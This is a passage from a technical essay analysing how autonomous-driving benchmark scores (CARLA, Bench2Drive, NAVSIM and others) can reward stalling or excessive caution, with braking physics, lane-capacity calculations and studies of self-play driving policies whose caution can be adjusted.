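The third row assumes that collisions happen independently, so some drives have none and raise the average score. Continuing and stopping then score the same under the new rule, but if the expected number of collisions is higher, stopping scores better. A car that has driven an easy stretch perfectly and can detect a hard one ahead may therefore still improve its score by stopping.

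The new rule removes the incentive when infractions occur at a constant rate. This table is for a car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre on a 10.3 km route. The last column uses Zimmerlin and colleagues' proposed alternative, which multiplies route completion by I, the infraction factor per kilometre.

| Where the car stops | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Factor per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
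| After 1.18 km | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Halfway | 0.6 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| At the end | 0.02 | 7.8 | 43 |

Under version 2.1, the second half of the route adds only about half a point. The alternative gives the car a much stronger reason to continue, but 43 points is generous for a car that has hit 17 vehicles. In *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2024), Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest multiplying every infraction factor by 0.2 to lower the scores, and they test this version on the practice routes. Driving on scored 5.02 and stopping after 1 km scored 0.98, compared with 0.70 and 4.81 under the official rule.

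### A penalty for crawling but not for parking

Both versions of the leaderboard also penalise slow driving. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, the simulator compares its speed with that of nearby vehicles. Version 2.0 multiplies the slowest cars' scores by 0.7 each time, leaving 24% after four quarters. Version 2.1 gives them a penalty of up to 0.4 each time, leaving 38%. Under either rule, crawling along the whole route lowers the score slightly more than hitting two vehicles.

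The penalty doesn't apply to a car that stops permanently, because it never completes another quarter. Zimmerlin's policy typically stopped before completing its first quarter. The rule also bases its standard on the surrounding traffic, so it has no standard to apply on an empty road.

Some hazards can block a car indefinitely. After four minutes, the simulator releases the car and penalises it as much as for running a red light. This penalty gives a policy some reason to attempt an uncertain pass, though waiting still scores better than hitting a vehicle.

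### Shorter routes

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) criticises the driving score for punishing infractions so heavily that it encourages over-conservative driving. Its benchmark keeps the version 2.0 formula but reduces the problem by using short routes. Each of the 220 routes has one hazard and is about 150 metres long, which leaves a car little opportunity to accumulate infractions.

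Stopping can still earn a higher score if the hazard comes late. A car that stops for good just before a hazard 80% of the way along the route keeps 80 points, while one that hits a vehicle there and then finishes the route gets 60. Bench2Drive therefore also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time and without any infraction, and both of these cars would fail by that measure.

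### How a comfort score came to measure standing still

Bench2Drive later added a comfort score, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examine in *Comfortably Stuck*. The score is the share of one-second segments in each drive where acceleration, jerk and turning motion all stay within limits that nuPlan derived from human driving.

Suppose a car gives a rough ride for 20 seconds and then gets stuck for 60. It scores 75% because 60 of its 80 one-second segments are comfortable. A car that completes the route in 20 seconds with five rough segments also scores 75%.

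Errors in the code made this worse. Besides the jerk errors described in the previous section, the code compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflated the rates by a factor of about 57. It also smoothed each segment separately, which created false jolts at the edges. Almost every segment in which a car moved failed, so nearly all the segments rated comfortable came from cars standing still.

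Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight driving models on all 220 routes and calculated comfort in three ways.

| Model | Time stationary | Original comfort | Code corrected | Comfort by distance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46 | 57 | 37 | 46 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39 | 79 | 73 | 38 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 32 | 37 | 26 | 88 |
| CaRL | 25% | 23 | 61 | 72 | 82 |
| Orion | 23% | 15 | 70 | 76 | 75 |
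| PDM-Lite | 20% | 23 | 33 | 36 | 97 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 20 | 26 | 29 | 94 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 8 | 24 | 50 | 87 |

For most of the models, the original comfort score is close to the percentage of time the car is stationary, and the two have a correlation of 0.97. VAD and UniAD have the highest original comfort scores and the lowest driving scores.

Correcting the code reduced the correlation with stationary time only to 0.66, because seconds spent stationary still counted as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore scored comfort by distance instead of time, dividing each route into 100 equal stretches. A stretch counts as comfortable only if the car stays within the limits throughout it, and waiting adds no stretches. The correlation fell to 0.06. They point out that the new measure was designed to lower it, so the low figure isn't independent evidence that the measure captures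 comfort well.

As a separate check, they compared comfort with speed relative to the surrounding traffic, which Bench2Drive calls efficiency. Faster driving should usually be less comfortable. The correlation was −0.69 with the distance-based measure but only −0.41 with the original one, though eight models are too few to be sure of either correlation.

### The supposed conflict between comfort and good driving

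The original comfort score had a correlation of −0.73 with the driving score, which suggested that good driving had to be rough. With the distance-based measure, the correlation weakened to −0.42, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight.

Differences in speed may explain even that weaker link. Models that stall or crawl get low driving scores because they leave routes unfinished, while faster models tend to be less comfortable. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues adjusted for speed, the correlation became +0.45, which could again be due to chance. With the original comfort score, the correlation was still −0.80 after the same adjustment.

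The data therefore show no sign that a policy must drive roughly to score well at a given speed, though a weaker conflict between smoothness and score could remain undetected. A team that trusted the original score might have accepted harsh braking as necessary for driving well, or made its car wait more and reported the result as improved comfort.

### Leaving speed out of the score

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) dropped the comfort score from their results in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* because, among twenty published methods, one of the weakest drivers had the highest comfort score. They also object that the comfort limits come from ordinary driving, while Bench2Drive tests emergencies in which hard braking may be correct.

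Bench2Drive, unlike the CARLA Leaderboard, reports speed separately and leaves it out of the driving score, so a slow car can still score very high. In a comparison of nine policies on 48 routes, SparseDriveV2 had the best driving score, 94.6, but averaged 92% of the speed of surrounding vehicles, while the others averaged between 108% and 188%. On the 220 standard routes in *Comfortably Stuck*, however, the same model averaged 212%, so its caution depends strongly on the test.

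Their own planner predicts a path and then chooses a speed explicitly. It rates seven speeds, from 0 to 12 m/s, for the risk of a collision and of running a red light or stop sign. It allows a speed if all its safety ratings exceed a threshold, and a simple rule picks one of the allowed speeds. If none is allowed, the car brakes to a stop. Changing the threshold and the rule changes how the car drives without retraining it.

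| Perception network | Threshold | Speed chosen | Speed relative to traffic | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.5 | Median | 174% | 73.6 | 48% |
| UniAD | 0.3 | Median | 176% | 74.3 | 49% |
| UniAD | 0.3 | Fastest | 253% | 69.5 | 40% |
| VAD | 0.5 | Median | 173% | 71.2 | 43% |
| VAD | 0.3 | Median | 179% | 75.0 | 47% |
| VAD | 0.3 | Fastest | 251% | 74.5 | 49% |

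The stricter threshold made both cars slightly slower and lowered their driving scores, partly because they occasionally stalled, even though the benchmark ignores speed. Choosing the fastest allowed speed lowered the UniAD version's score by almost five points, so the slower choice was useful for that car. With the same change, the VAD version drove 40% faster, lost only half a point and completed slightly more routes successfully, but a ranking by driving score alone would still put its slower setting first.

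### Progress as one term among several

CARLA multiplies safety by progress, whereas NAVSIM, which scores planned paths in recorded traffic, treats progress as one of several terms that it adds up. In version 2, the score for a scene is

safety checks × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16.

The safety checks cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. Failing one can reduce the whole score to zero. The consistency term, officially called extended comfort, compares successive plans.

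A car that stands still in its lane can pass every safety check and keep 11 of the 16 points. nuPlan gives progress the same weight, but it also multiplies the total by zero if the car makes less than a fifth of the human driver's progress. A car that stands still while the human drives on therefore scores zero.

NAVSIM's harder test multiplies the scores from two stages, so a stationary car could score at most (11/16)², or 47 points out of 100. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared six planners, the best of which scored 38, but did not test one that simply stops. The scenes usually begin with the car moving, so an abrupt stop could fail the comfort and consistency terms. A car that failed both terms in both stages would score at most 19, below all six planners.

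Their own planner shows how the formula can favour slower driving. It raised the total score from 31.9 to 38.0, although its progress score in the second stage fell from 89.6 to 78.8, which takes 3.4 points off the weighted average. The collision score rose from 79.9 to 90.3, which increases the total by about 13% because it multiplies the rest of the score. The planner was safer as well as slower, so these results don't prove that it was over-cautious.

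### Progress compared with what?

NAVSIM's progress term divides the distance the car would cover by the distance a rule-based planner would cover, and caps the result at 1. Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) object in *StyleDrive* that a car gets full marks once it matches this planner, even if it drives more hesitantly or aggressively than a person would. A slow car therefore gets a perfect progress score if the planner is just as slow.

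They compare the car with the human driver in the recording instead:

progress = 1 − 1.2 × ((car's distance − human's distance) / tolerance)², but never below 0.

The distances cover four seconds, and the tolerance is between 3 and 7 metres, depending on how far the human drove. If the human drove 32 metres, and the rule-based planner and the car both plan to drive 28, NAVSIM gives the car a progress score of 1. The new formula, with a tolerance of 6 metres in this case, gives it 0.47. A car that planned to drive 36 metres would also get 0.47, since the formula penalises going too far as much as falling short.

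Under this standard, a car that obeys the speed limit could lose points for falling behind human drivers, many of whom exceed it, as He and colleagues found.

Cautious driving still scored well under the new formula. Hao and colleagues trained a planner that takes a driving style as an input, then fixed that style for every scene. The conservative style had the lowest progress score but the highest total of the three, 83.9, compared with 83.5 for normal and 83.0 for aggressive driving. The safety and comfort terms do not penalise excessive caution. Matching the style to each scene scored 84.1, so the differences between all four totals are small.

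### High scorers that brake too late

A policy can also score highly on a benchmark and still drive with too little caution. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading policies on 100 new CARLA scenarios with roadworks, people crossing unexpectedly and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. LEAD, a version of TFv6, scored 94.7 on Bench2Drive but 40.0 on these scenarios, and SimLingo's score fell from 85.1 to 41.0. In the ten scenarios with people crossing unexpectedly, LEAD collided in seven and SimLingo in five.

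In one scenario, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. The child appeared in LEAD's camera 1.2 seconds before the collision. The car alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo had only 0.65 seconds from when the child became visible, and hit the child at 36 km/h without sustained braking. Full braking at 8 m/s² could have cut its speed by nearly 19 km/h in that time, but stopping from 36 km/h would have taken about 1.25 seconds. To avoid the child by braking alone, the car would have had to approach more slowly.

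LEAD also became blocked in 33 of the 100 scenarios and SimLingo in 19. Roadworks or an earlier mistake may have trapped some of these cars, so the counts don't measure caution. But they show that a policy can brake too late in one place and get stuck in another, which can't be seen from an average score.

Sahu and colleagues propose a stricter score with extra penalties for hitting roadwork equipment, drifting out of the lane and crashing without having slowed in the last 20 simulation steps. This score can still favor excessive caution because they multiply it by a comfort score that uses 20-step segments, the same design that lets a stationary car earn credit for comfort on Bench2Drive. The two policies score 36.9 and 37.6 before this multiplication and 11.9 and 15.3 after it, so nearly all of SimLingo's lead comes from the comfort score.

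A policy that ignores traffic can also do surprisingly well. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on its route. On ten Bench2Drive routes it scored 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD under the standard rules.

### What a better score needs

A parked car should score zero, so a benchmark has to multiply its other terms by progress, as CARLA does. It should count infractions per kilometre, so that ending the drive early doesn't protect the score. It should also compare speed with a measure that is available even on an empty road, such as a reference driver's travel time, and measure comfort per metre driven.

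A simple score could multiply three factors: route completion, CARLA's version 2.0 infraction factor averaged per kilometre, and the reference time for the distance the car covered divided by the time it took. This example leaves out comfort to keep it short. On a 10 km route, five cars would score as follows.

| Drive | Score |
|---|---|
| Parks at the start | 0 |
| Stops halfway, no infractions | 50 |
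| Drives the whole route at half the reference speed, no infractions | 50 |
| Drives at the reference speed and hits one vehicle | 95 |
| Drives at the reference speed and hits 17 vehicles | 42 |

The formula no longer rewards parking, but it does reward recklessness, because a car that crashes every 10 km outscores one that drives slowly and never crashes. For the two to tie, the factor for hitting a vehicle would have to be about 0.001 instead of 0.60. Any single score depends on a judgement like this about how much speed is worth one crash, so a benchmark should also publish collisions per kilometre and travel time. Its designers can check the formula before release by scoring a parked car and a car that ignores traffic. Both should get the lowest scores.

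## What does caution cost, and how much of the cost is necessary?

Deciding how much speed to give up to prevent one crash requires knowing how much a safety margin slows the car. Simple mechanics is enough to calculate this for two common kinds of caution: slowing down when visibility is limited, and keeping a long gap to the vehicle in front. Only experiments can show whether learned policies give up more speed than these margins require.

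### Stopping within the visible distance

Suppose a car can see R metres of clear road, and something stationary may lie just beyond. At speed v, the car covers v × t metres during its reaction time t and another v²/(2b) metres while braking at a rate b. It can always stop in time if

v × t + v²/(2b) ≤ R.

The highest speed that satisfies this condition is

v = √(b²t² + 2bR) − bt.

A car that can see 50 metres ahead, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can drive at 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h, and still stop within that distance. If the designers assume a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s², the speed drops to 14.6 m/s, or 52 km/h. The road and the sensors are the same in both cases, and the road may well be empty. Where the speed limit is 80 km/h, the first set of assumptions barely slows the car, while the second slows it by about a third, so that each kilometre takes 69 seconds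 instead of 46.

The braking assumption matters more than the reaction time assumption. Doubling the reaction time alone lowers the speed from 21.7 to 19.2 m/s, but halving the braking alone lowers it to 15.9 m/s.

| Visible distance | Speed with 0.5 s and 6 m/s² | Speed with 1 s and 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 14.6 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 50 m | 21.7 m/s | 14.6 m/s |
| 100 m | 31.8 m/s | 21.7 m/s |
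| 200 m | 46.1 m/s | 31.8 m/s |

Choosing the wider margin has exactly the same effect as halving how far the car can see. So a car with excellent sensors and pessimistic assumptions may drive no faster than one with poor sensors and optimistic assumptions.

### When the wider margin is needed

A car travelling at 14.6 m/s that can actually brake at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay stops in 25 metres. If it can see 50 metres ahead, it stops with 25 metres of visible road to spare.

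A car needs to be more cautious on a slippery road. If its tyres have a friction coefficient of about 0.3, it cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². A car that entered such a stretch at 21.7 m/s (78 km/h), expecting to brake twice as hard, would hit an obstacle 50 metres away at about 55 km/h.

The spare distance is also necessary on a single-track lane, where the hidden object may be another car coming the other way. Both cars have to stop within the distance between them, so each can use only half of it. With good brakes and a view of 50 metres, the highest speed at which each can stop in time is again 14.6 m/s.

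Passenger comfort is a weaker reason to drive slowly. Braking at 3 m/s² is gentler than braking at 6 m/s², but the difference matters only when an obstacle appears. If that happens once in 1,000 km of road with a 50-metre view, the car drives for more than six extra hours to avoid one hard stop.

Some of a car's slowness on an empty road can be necessary, and some can come from the choice of safety margin. A policy that drives at 14.6 m/s in all these situations goes as slowly on a dry road as it would need to on a slippery one.

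### What a long gap costs the lane

A car of length L that keeps a time headway of h seconds takes up v × h + L metres of its lane. If every car does the same, the number passing a fixed point each hour is

3,600 × v / (v × h + L).

A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s carries about 1,660 vehicles an hour at a headway of 2 seconds, but only about 170 at 21 seconds, which is roughly the headway of the timid follower in ARC.

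The stopping formula gives an upper limit on how much of such a gap could be useful. Under the strictest filter assumption considered earlier, that the vehicle ahead may stop instantly, the car behind needs a gap equal to its full stopping distance.

| Following rule at 30 m/s | Gap | Headway | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2-second headway | 60 m | 2 s | 1,660 |
| Leader may stop instantly; follower reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² | 90 m | 3 s | 1,140 |
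| Leader may stop instantly; follower reacts in 1 s and brakes at 3 m/s² | 180 m | 6 s | 580 |
| Headway of 21 seconds | 630 m | 21 s | 170 |

Even with weak brakes and a slow reaction, a following car would need at most 180 metres to avoid hitting the leader, whatever the leader did, so the remaining 450 metres add no protection against that collision.

Halving the speed at a headway of 2 seconds cuts the number of vehicles the lane carries by only 7%, to about 1,540 an hour, but doubles the time each journey takes. On a road with no chance to overtake, everyone behind the slow car is delayed too.

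A few cars that follow at a long distance can greatly reduce a lane's capacity. If one car in ten keeps a headway of 21 seconds and the rest keep 2, the average car takes up 122 metres of lane instead of 65, and the flow falls to about 890 vehicles an hour. These losses arise only when the lane is full and nobody fills the gaps. On a quiet road with 100 vehicles an hour, a long gap delays hardly anyone.

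### Moving along the frontier and moving it outwards

Widening a margin makes a car safer but slower. This moves it along the safety-performance frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both. Moving the frontier outwards makes a car faster at the same risk or safer at the same speed. In the stopping formula, a more cautious assumption about the brakes only moves the car along the frontier, but better sensors move the frontier outwards. If the car can see 100 metres ahead instead of 50, it can drive at 31.8 m/s instead of 21.7 under the tighter margin and still always stop in time.

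Better information can also reduce the caution a policy needs. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 and left it out of the policy's input. On a flat bend with a radius of 20 metres, the tyres lose their grip at 11.7 m/s with the lowest value and at 16.0 m/s with the highest. A policy that cannot estimate the grip has to take the bend no faster than 11.7 m/s to be safe in every case. A policy that could measure the grip could safely go faster whenever the friction was higher.

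Learned policies have no formula relating speed to crash risk, so researchers have to measure both, preferably at several levels of caution. Suppose a policy has a cautious setting that takes 90 seconds per kilometre and crashes twice per million kilometres, and a bold setting that takes 70 seconds and crashes six times. A new policy takes 70 seconds and crashes four times. It is faster but less safe than the cautious setting, so that comparison alone is inconclusive. The comparison with the bold setting shows an improvement, because the new policy crashes less often at the same speed.

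Comparing a policy with a mix of the two settings can also show that it is wasteful. Choosing the setting by coin toss before each drive would average 80 seconds and four crashes. Any policy that takes 80 seconds and crashes five times is therefore inside the frontier, even though neither setting alone beats it on both measures.

### Being timid only where it helps

In an early experiment, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues tried to combine a timid driver's safety with an aggressive driver's speed (*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, 2020). Their method, H-REIL, trained one network to imitate both styles. The timid style slows down at the slightest risk, while the aggressive one drives fast and often crashes. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, then chose which style to use for the next few steps.

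Switching can save time without adding risk if the danger is confined to part of the road. Suppose a 200-metre drive has one risky stretch of 40 metres. A timid car driving at 5 m/s throughout takes 40 seconds, and an aggressive car driving at 10 m/s takes 20. A car that slows from 10 m/s to 5 m/s only for the risky stretch takes 24 seconds, and it drives as slowly as the timid car where a crash is possible.

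Cao and colleagues tested this idea in five situations, including a vehicle ahead that stops suddenly, a vehicle that cuts in from the opposite direction, and a left turn with oncoming traffic hidden behind a truck. In half of the runs, they removed the threatening vehicle or made it unable to hit the car being tested. A car that always drove cautiously would therefore lose time in many runs for no benefit.

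H-REIL's collision rate was similar to the timid policy's, and it finished sooner. If the collision rates were really equal, some of the timid policy's delay was unnecessary. But each result was an average of 100 test runs, which is too few to rule out a small difference in safety.

A car that picked one of the two styles at random at each decision took about as long as H-REIL but crashed more often. Both cars had the same two styles available, so H-REIL's advantage came from choosing the right moments to be timid. Plots of the cars' positions show that H-REIL usually chose the timid style where the paths could cross and the aggressive one elsewhere.

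Imitating a mixture of timid and aggressive drives did not achieve this. The policy learned both styles but not when to use each. When the car had to cross traffic at a junction, its drives fell into two groups. One group took 20 to 22 seconds and crashed more often than the other, which took 25 to 28 seconds.

People also preferred the switching car. When Cao and colleagues asked 49 online participants to rate merging manoeuvres on a seven-point scale, H-REIL scored significantly higher than the timid, aggressive and imitating policies (p < 0.005).

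The switching policy succeeded partly because of how the researchers set up the problem. They chose the penalties for time and collisions so that the policy would not settle on one style. They also designed the dangerous situations by hand, so it is unclear how well the switching would work in situations the policy had not practised.

### Setting caution after training

Gigaflow, the self-play system that Sisask and colleagues tried to match, can drive in a range of styles. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated driver its own reward weights and included those weights in the policy's input, a technique called reward conditioning. The action that earns the most reward in a scene can depend on the driver's collision weight, so the network learns how to drive for each combination of weights. After training, an engineer can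 change the driving style by changing the weights in the input, without changing the network.

A collision in Gigaflow subtracts α + 0.1 × v points, where v is the speed in m/s and α is the adjustable weight, between 0 and 3. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. Suppose a car at 5 m/s could enter a junction now with a 1% chance of a crash, or wait and lose 0.02 points. The expected collision penalty is 0.005 points if α = 0, so entering scores better, but it rises to 0.035 points if α = 3, so waiting scores better.

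The drivers cannot see each other's weights, so a driver approaching the junction has to cope with both cautious and reckless neighbours. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say this makes the policy more robust.

The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and was then tested on public benchmarks without further training. On one of them, nuPlan, it beat PDM-Hybrid, a strong earlier planner, on most measures.

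| nuPlan measure | PDM-Hybrid | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| Time to collision | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Comfort | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Driving in the right direction | 99.9 | 99.6 |

Gigaflow's gain in progress is clear, but its advantage in avoiding collisions amounts to about three of the 1,118 scenes. The safest conclusion is that Gigaflow made more progress without a measurable loss of safety. PDM-Hybrid was therefore giving up some progress needlessly.

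On long CARLA routes, Gigaflow had 60% fewer vehicle collisions than an expert driver with hand-written rules and completed 99% of the route distance, compared with the expert's 94%. The expert sometimes got blocked, while Gigaflow's rate of blockages rounded to zero. But Gigaflow left the road more often than the expert and hit a few pedestrians.

### High weights do not guarantee a cautious driver

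Sisask and colleagues tested their policies with every reward weight, including the collision weight, at the highest value used in training. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic, this did not make the cars slow or safe.

| Driver | Distance driven, compared with the recorded humans | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded humans | 100% | 0.61% |
| Gigaflow | 107% | 0.43% |
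| Sisask and colleagues, Transformer | 120% | 2.20% |
| Sisask and colleagues, Deep Sets | 137% | 4.32% |

The human figure is not a real crash rate, because a replayed car cannot react and some scenes begin with vehicles already overlapping. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 of Gigaflow's collisions and judged that only five were collisions the policy both caused and could have avoided.

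Gigaflow drove slightly farther than the humans and rarely crashed, while the other two policies drove much farther and crashed more often. Part of the reason may be that their collision weight was at most 1, compared with at most 3 in Gigaflow. They also had smaller networks and less training, which may have affected how carefully they drove.

Sisask and colleagues also measured how the weights affected driving during the last tenth of training. Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. The collision weight had a similar pattern. About half of all collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of random pairs of cars would include one. Raising one car's collision weight helped little if the other car's was low, perhaps because one driver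 has limited ability to prevent a crash.

The collision weight may also have little effect on ordinary driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran Gigaflow with 200 random combinations of weights and checked which best explained the differences between the paths. The collision weight was not among the six most influential settings, which concerned the car's position in its lane, its alignment with the lane (two settings), how close it had to get to a goal, and comfort. In most scenes nobody is about to crash, so a car may take nearly the same path whatever the weight.

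Those results do not show how much speed the policy loses for a given gain in safety. Measuring that would require speed and crash rates at a series of collision weights, which neither team reports.

### Three million kilometres without a harsh penalty

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow with all the cars set to drive safely. They gave every car the highest collision weight, made it treat itself as 10 cm larger on each side, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. On average, a car drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of simulated driving, before it crashed or left the road.

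Those two figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, including waits at junctions and red lights. The 1.6 billion km of training took about 9,500 simulated years, which implies 19 km/h. The cautious cars therefore averaged about the same speed as the mixture of drivers in training. This comparison is rough because the two runs had different traffic and traffic lights, but I see no sign in it that the cautious setting made the cars drive very slowly.

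The collision penalty was not especially harsh either. A crash at 20 m/s, the top speed in this test, lost a car at most 5 points, the same number it earned by reaching five goals. Counting only that penalty, a car that crashed once for every six goals it reached would still gain points by driving. The cars crashed far less often than that, which suggests that most of their safety came from skill.

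The policies improved gradually. In one test, several lanes of traffic had to merge into a single lane to pass an obstruction. After 100 million training steps, counted over all the cars, the policies drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, but cars starting in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through. After 100 billion, every car got through without an incident. The additional training made the policy better at both avoiding crashes and making progress, so it moved the frontier between the two outwards.

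The choice of training data also affected whether cars reached their goals in time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded about 80% of the data, keeping the steps whose outcome differed most from the value network's prediction. In a smaller experiment without this filtering, the cars failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time.

All of this happened in simulation, and every other car in the long test was a copy that also drove carefully. Three million kilometres is more than three times the distance human drivers in the US cover per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because those drivers share the road with other people.

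### Adjustable styles have their own costs

A policy that has to learn many styles may learn each of them less well. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) added Gigaflow-style conditioning on three reward weights to a standard self-play policy, and the policy's goal score fell from 99.29% to 94.70%. The paper's own method, which gives each car a role instead of reward weights, scored 99.41%. The loss is therefore not inevitable, but an adjustable policy needs to be compared with a fixed one before anyone can assume that it performs as well.

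Adjustable caution alone does not prevent stalling. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses reward conditioning but also adds a small penalty for each time step to discourage stalling. Gigaflow has a time penalty that applies only while a car is moving or accelerating, so a parked car avoids it. Gigaflow's incentive to drive comes mainly from the rewards for reaching goals. It discounts rewards by only 0.1% per step, and each training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so the reward for a goal one minute away keeps 82% of its value.

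Styles can also help improve a policy. *CounterPlay* (2026) starts from a trained self-play policy and finds drives in which the policy failed. It then returns to an earlier point in each drive and searches for a driving style that avoids the failure. This might be a bold style if the car got stuck, or a cautious one if it crashed. As in H-REIL, the right amount of caution depends on the situation.

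### Safe scores on unfinished routes

A policy trained this way can still stop making progress when other vehicles behave strangely. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by self-play with randomised reward weights, then taught a second network to reproduce its decisions from camera images alone. They tested both in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic images of recorded streets.

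HUGSIM has four levels of difficulty. At the highest, surrounding vehicles may deliberately hit the car, and some pass through other vehicles on the way. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are for the original self-play driver, which receives exact positions instead of images.

| Level | No collision | Time to collision | Route completion | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
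| Medium | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Extreme | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

From the Easy level to the Extreme level, route completion falls by 71%, while the part of the score that combines safety and comfort falls by only 22%. Xiong and colleagues say that the camera-based policy responds conservatively to the hostile traffic, which preserves safety but often keeps it from completing the route. The policy scored 0.15 at the Extreme level, compared with 0.26 for ECO, an earlier planner that learned from human driving.

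The no-collision score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It is the share of checks, made every half second, at which the car is not in a collision. If a crash ends the drive, a car that crashes after 12 seconds can still score 0.96. Low completion could therefore partly reflect crashes that cut drives short, as well as cautious driving.

Some of the scenes may also be impossible to complete. Xiong and colleagues point to implausible starting positions at the Extreme level, and stopping may be the best response to a vehicle that drives through others. Hostile traffic cannot be the only problem, though, because the driver completed less of the Medium routes than of the Hard ones. Running the same scenes with several collision weights would show whether the driver gets further with a lower weight and how many more crashes it has.

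### Public roads

Driverless cars that stall already cause trouble in traffic. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, told the industry that an automated vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders endangers the public. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that the agency required robotaxi operators to attend meetings by the end of the month and present solutions. Emergency service leaders had told the regulator that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, were getting worse, and described cars that froze on active roads and disrupted emergency work.

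The training effects described in earlier sections are not known to cause robotaxi failures. A robotaxi may stop because of a sensor fault, a hand-written rule, an unfamiliar scene or a wait for remote help, and from outside it can look just like a car whose policy learned to stay parked.

The same fleets are also sometimes not cautious enough. Leong reports frequent traffic violations and cars that failed to interpret basic safety markings, and links to a report of a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child near a school. Waymo's recall in November 2026 was also over too little caution. Making every car more cautious or less cautious would therefore be a poor remedy.

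Needless braking is risky even when the road ahead is empty, because there may be a vehicle behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 14 m/s, 14 metres apart, and the one in front suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², the cars collide with a speed difference of 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind reacts as before, the cars stay more than 10 metres apart. A false alarm is therefore much less dangerous if the car brakes gently at first, provided that it can still brake hard for a real obstacle.

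PlusAI (2026), a self-driving company, argues that legal but unnatural driving confuses people, so a careful driver who does something unexpected can be hit from behind. It also says that self-play teaches cars to cooperate, for example by letting another vehicle merge. The company offers no crash data. The braking example shows that such rear-end collisions are physically plausible, but not how often they happen.
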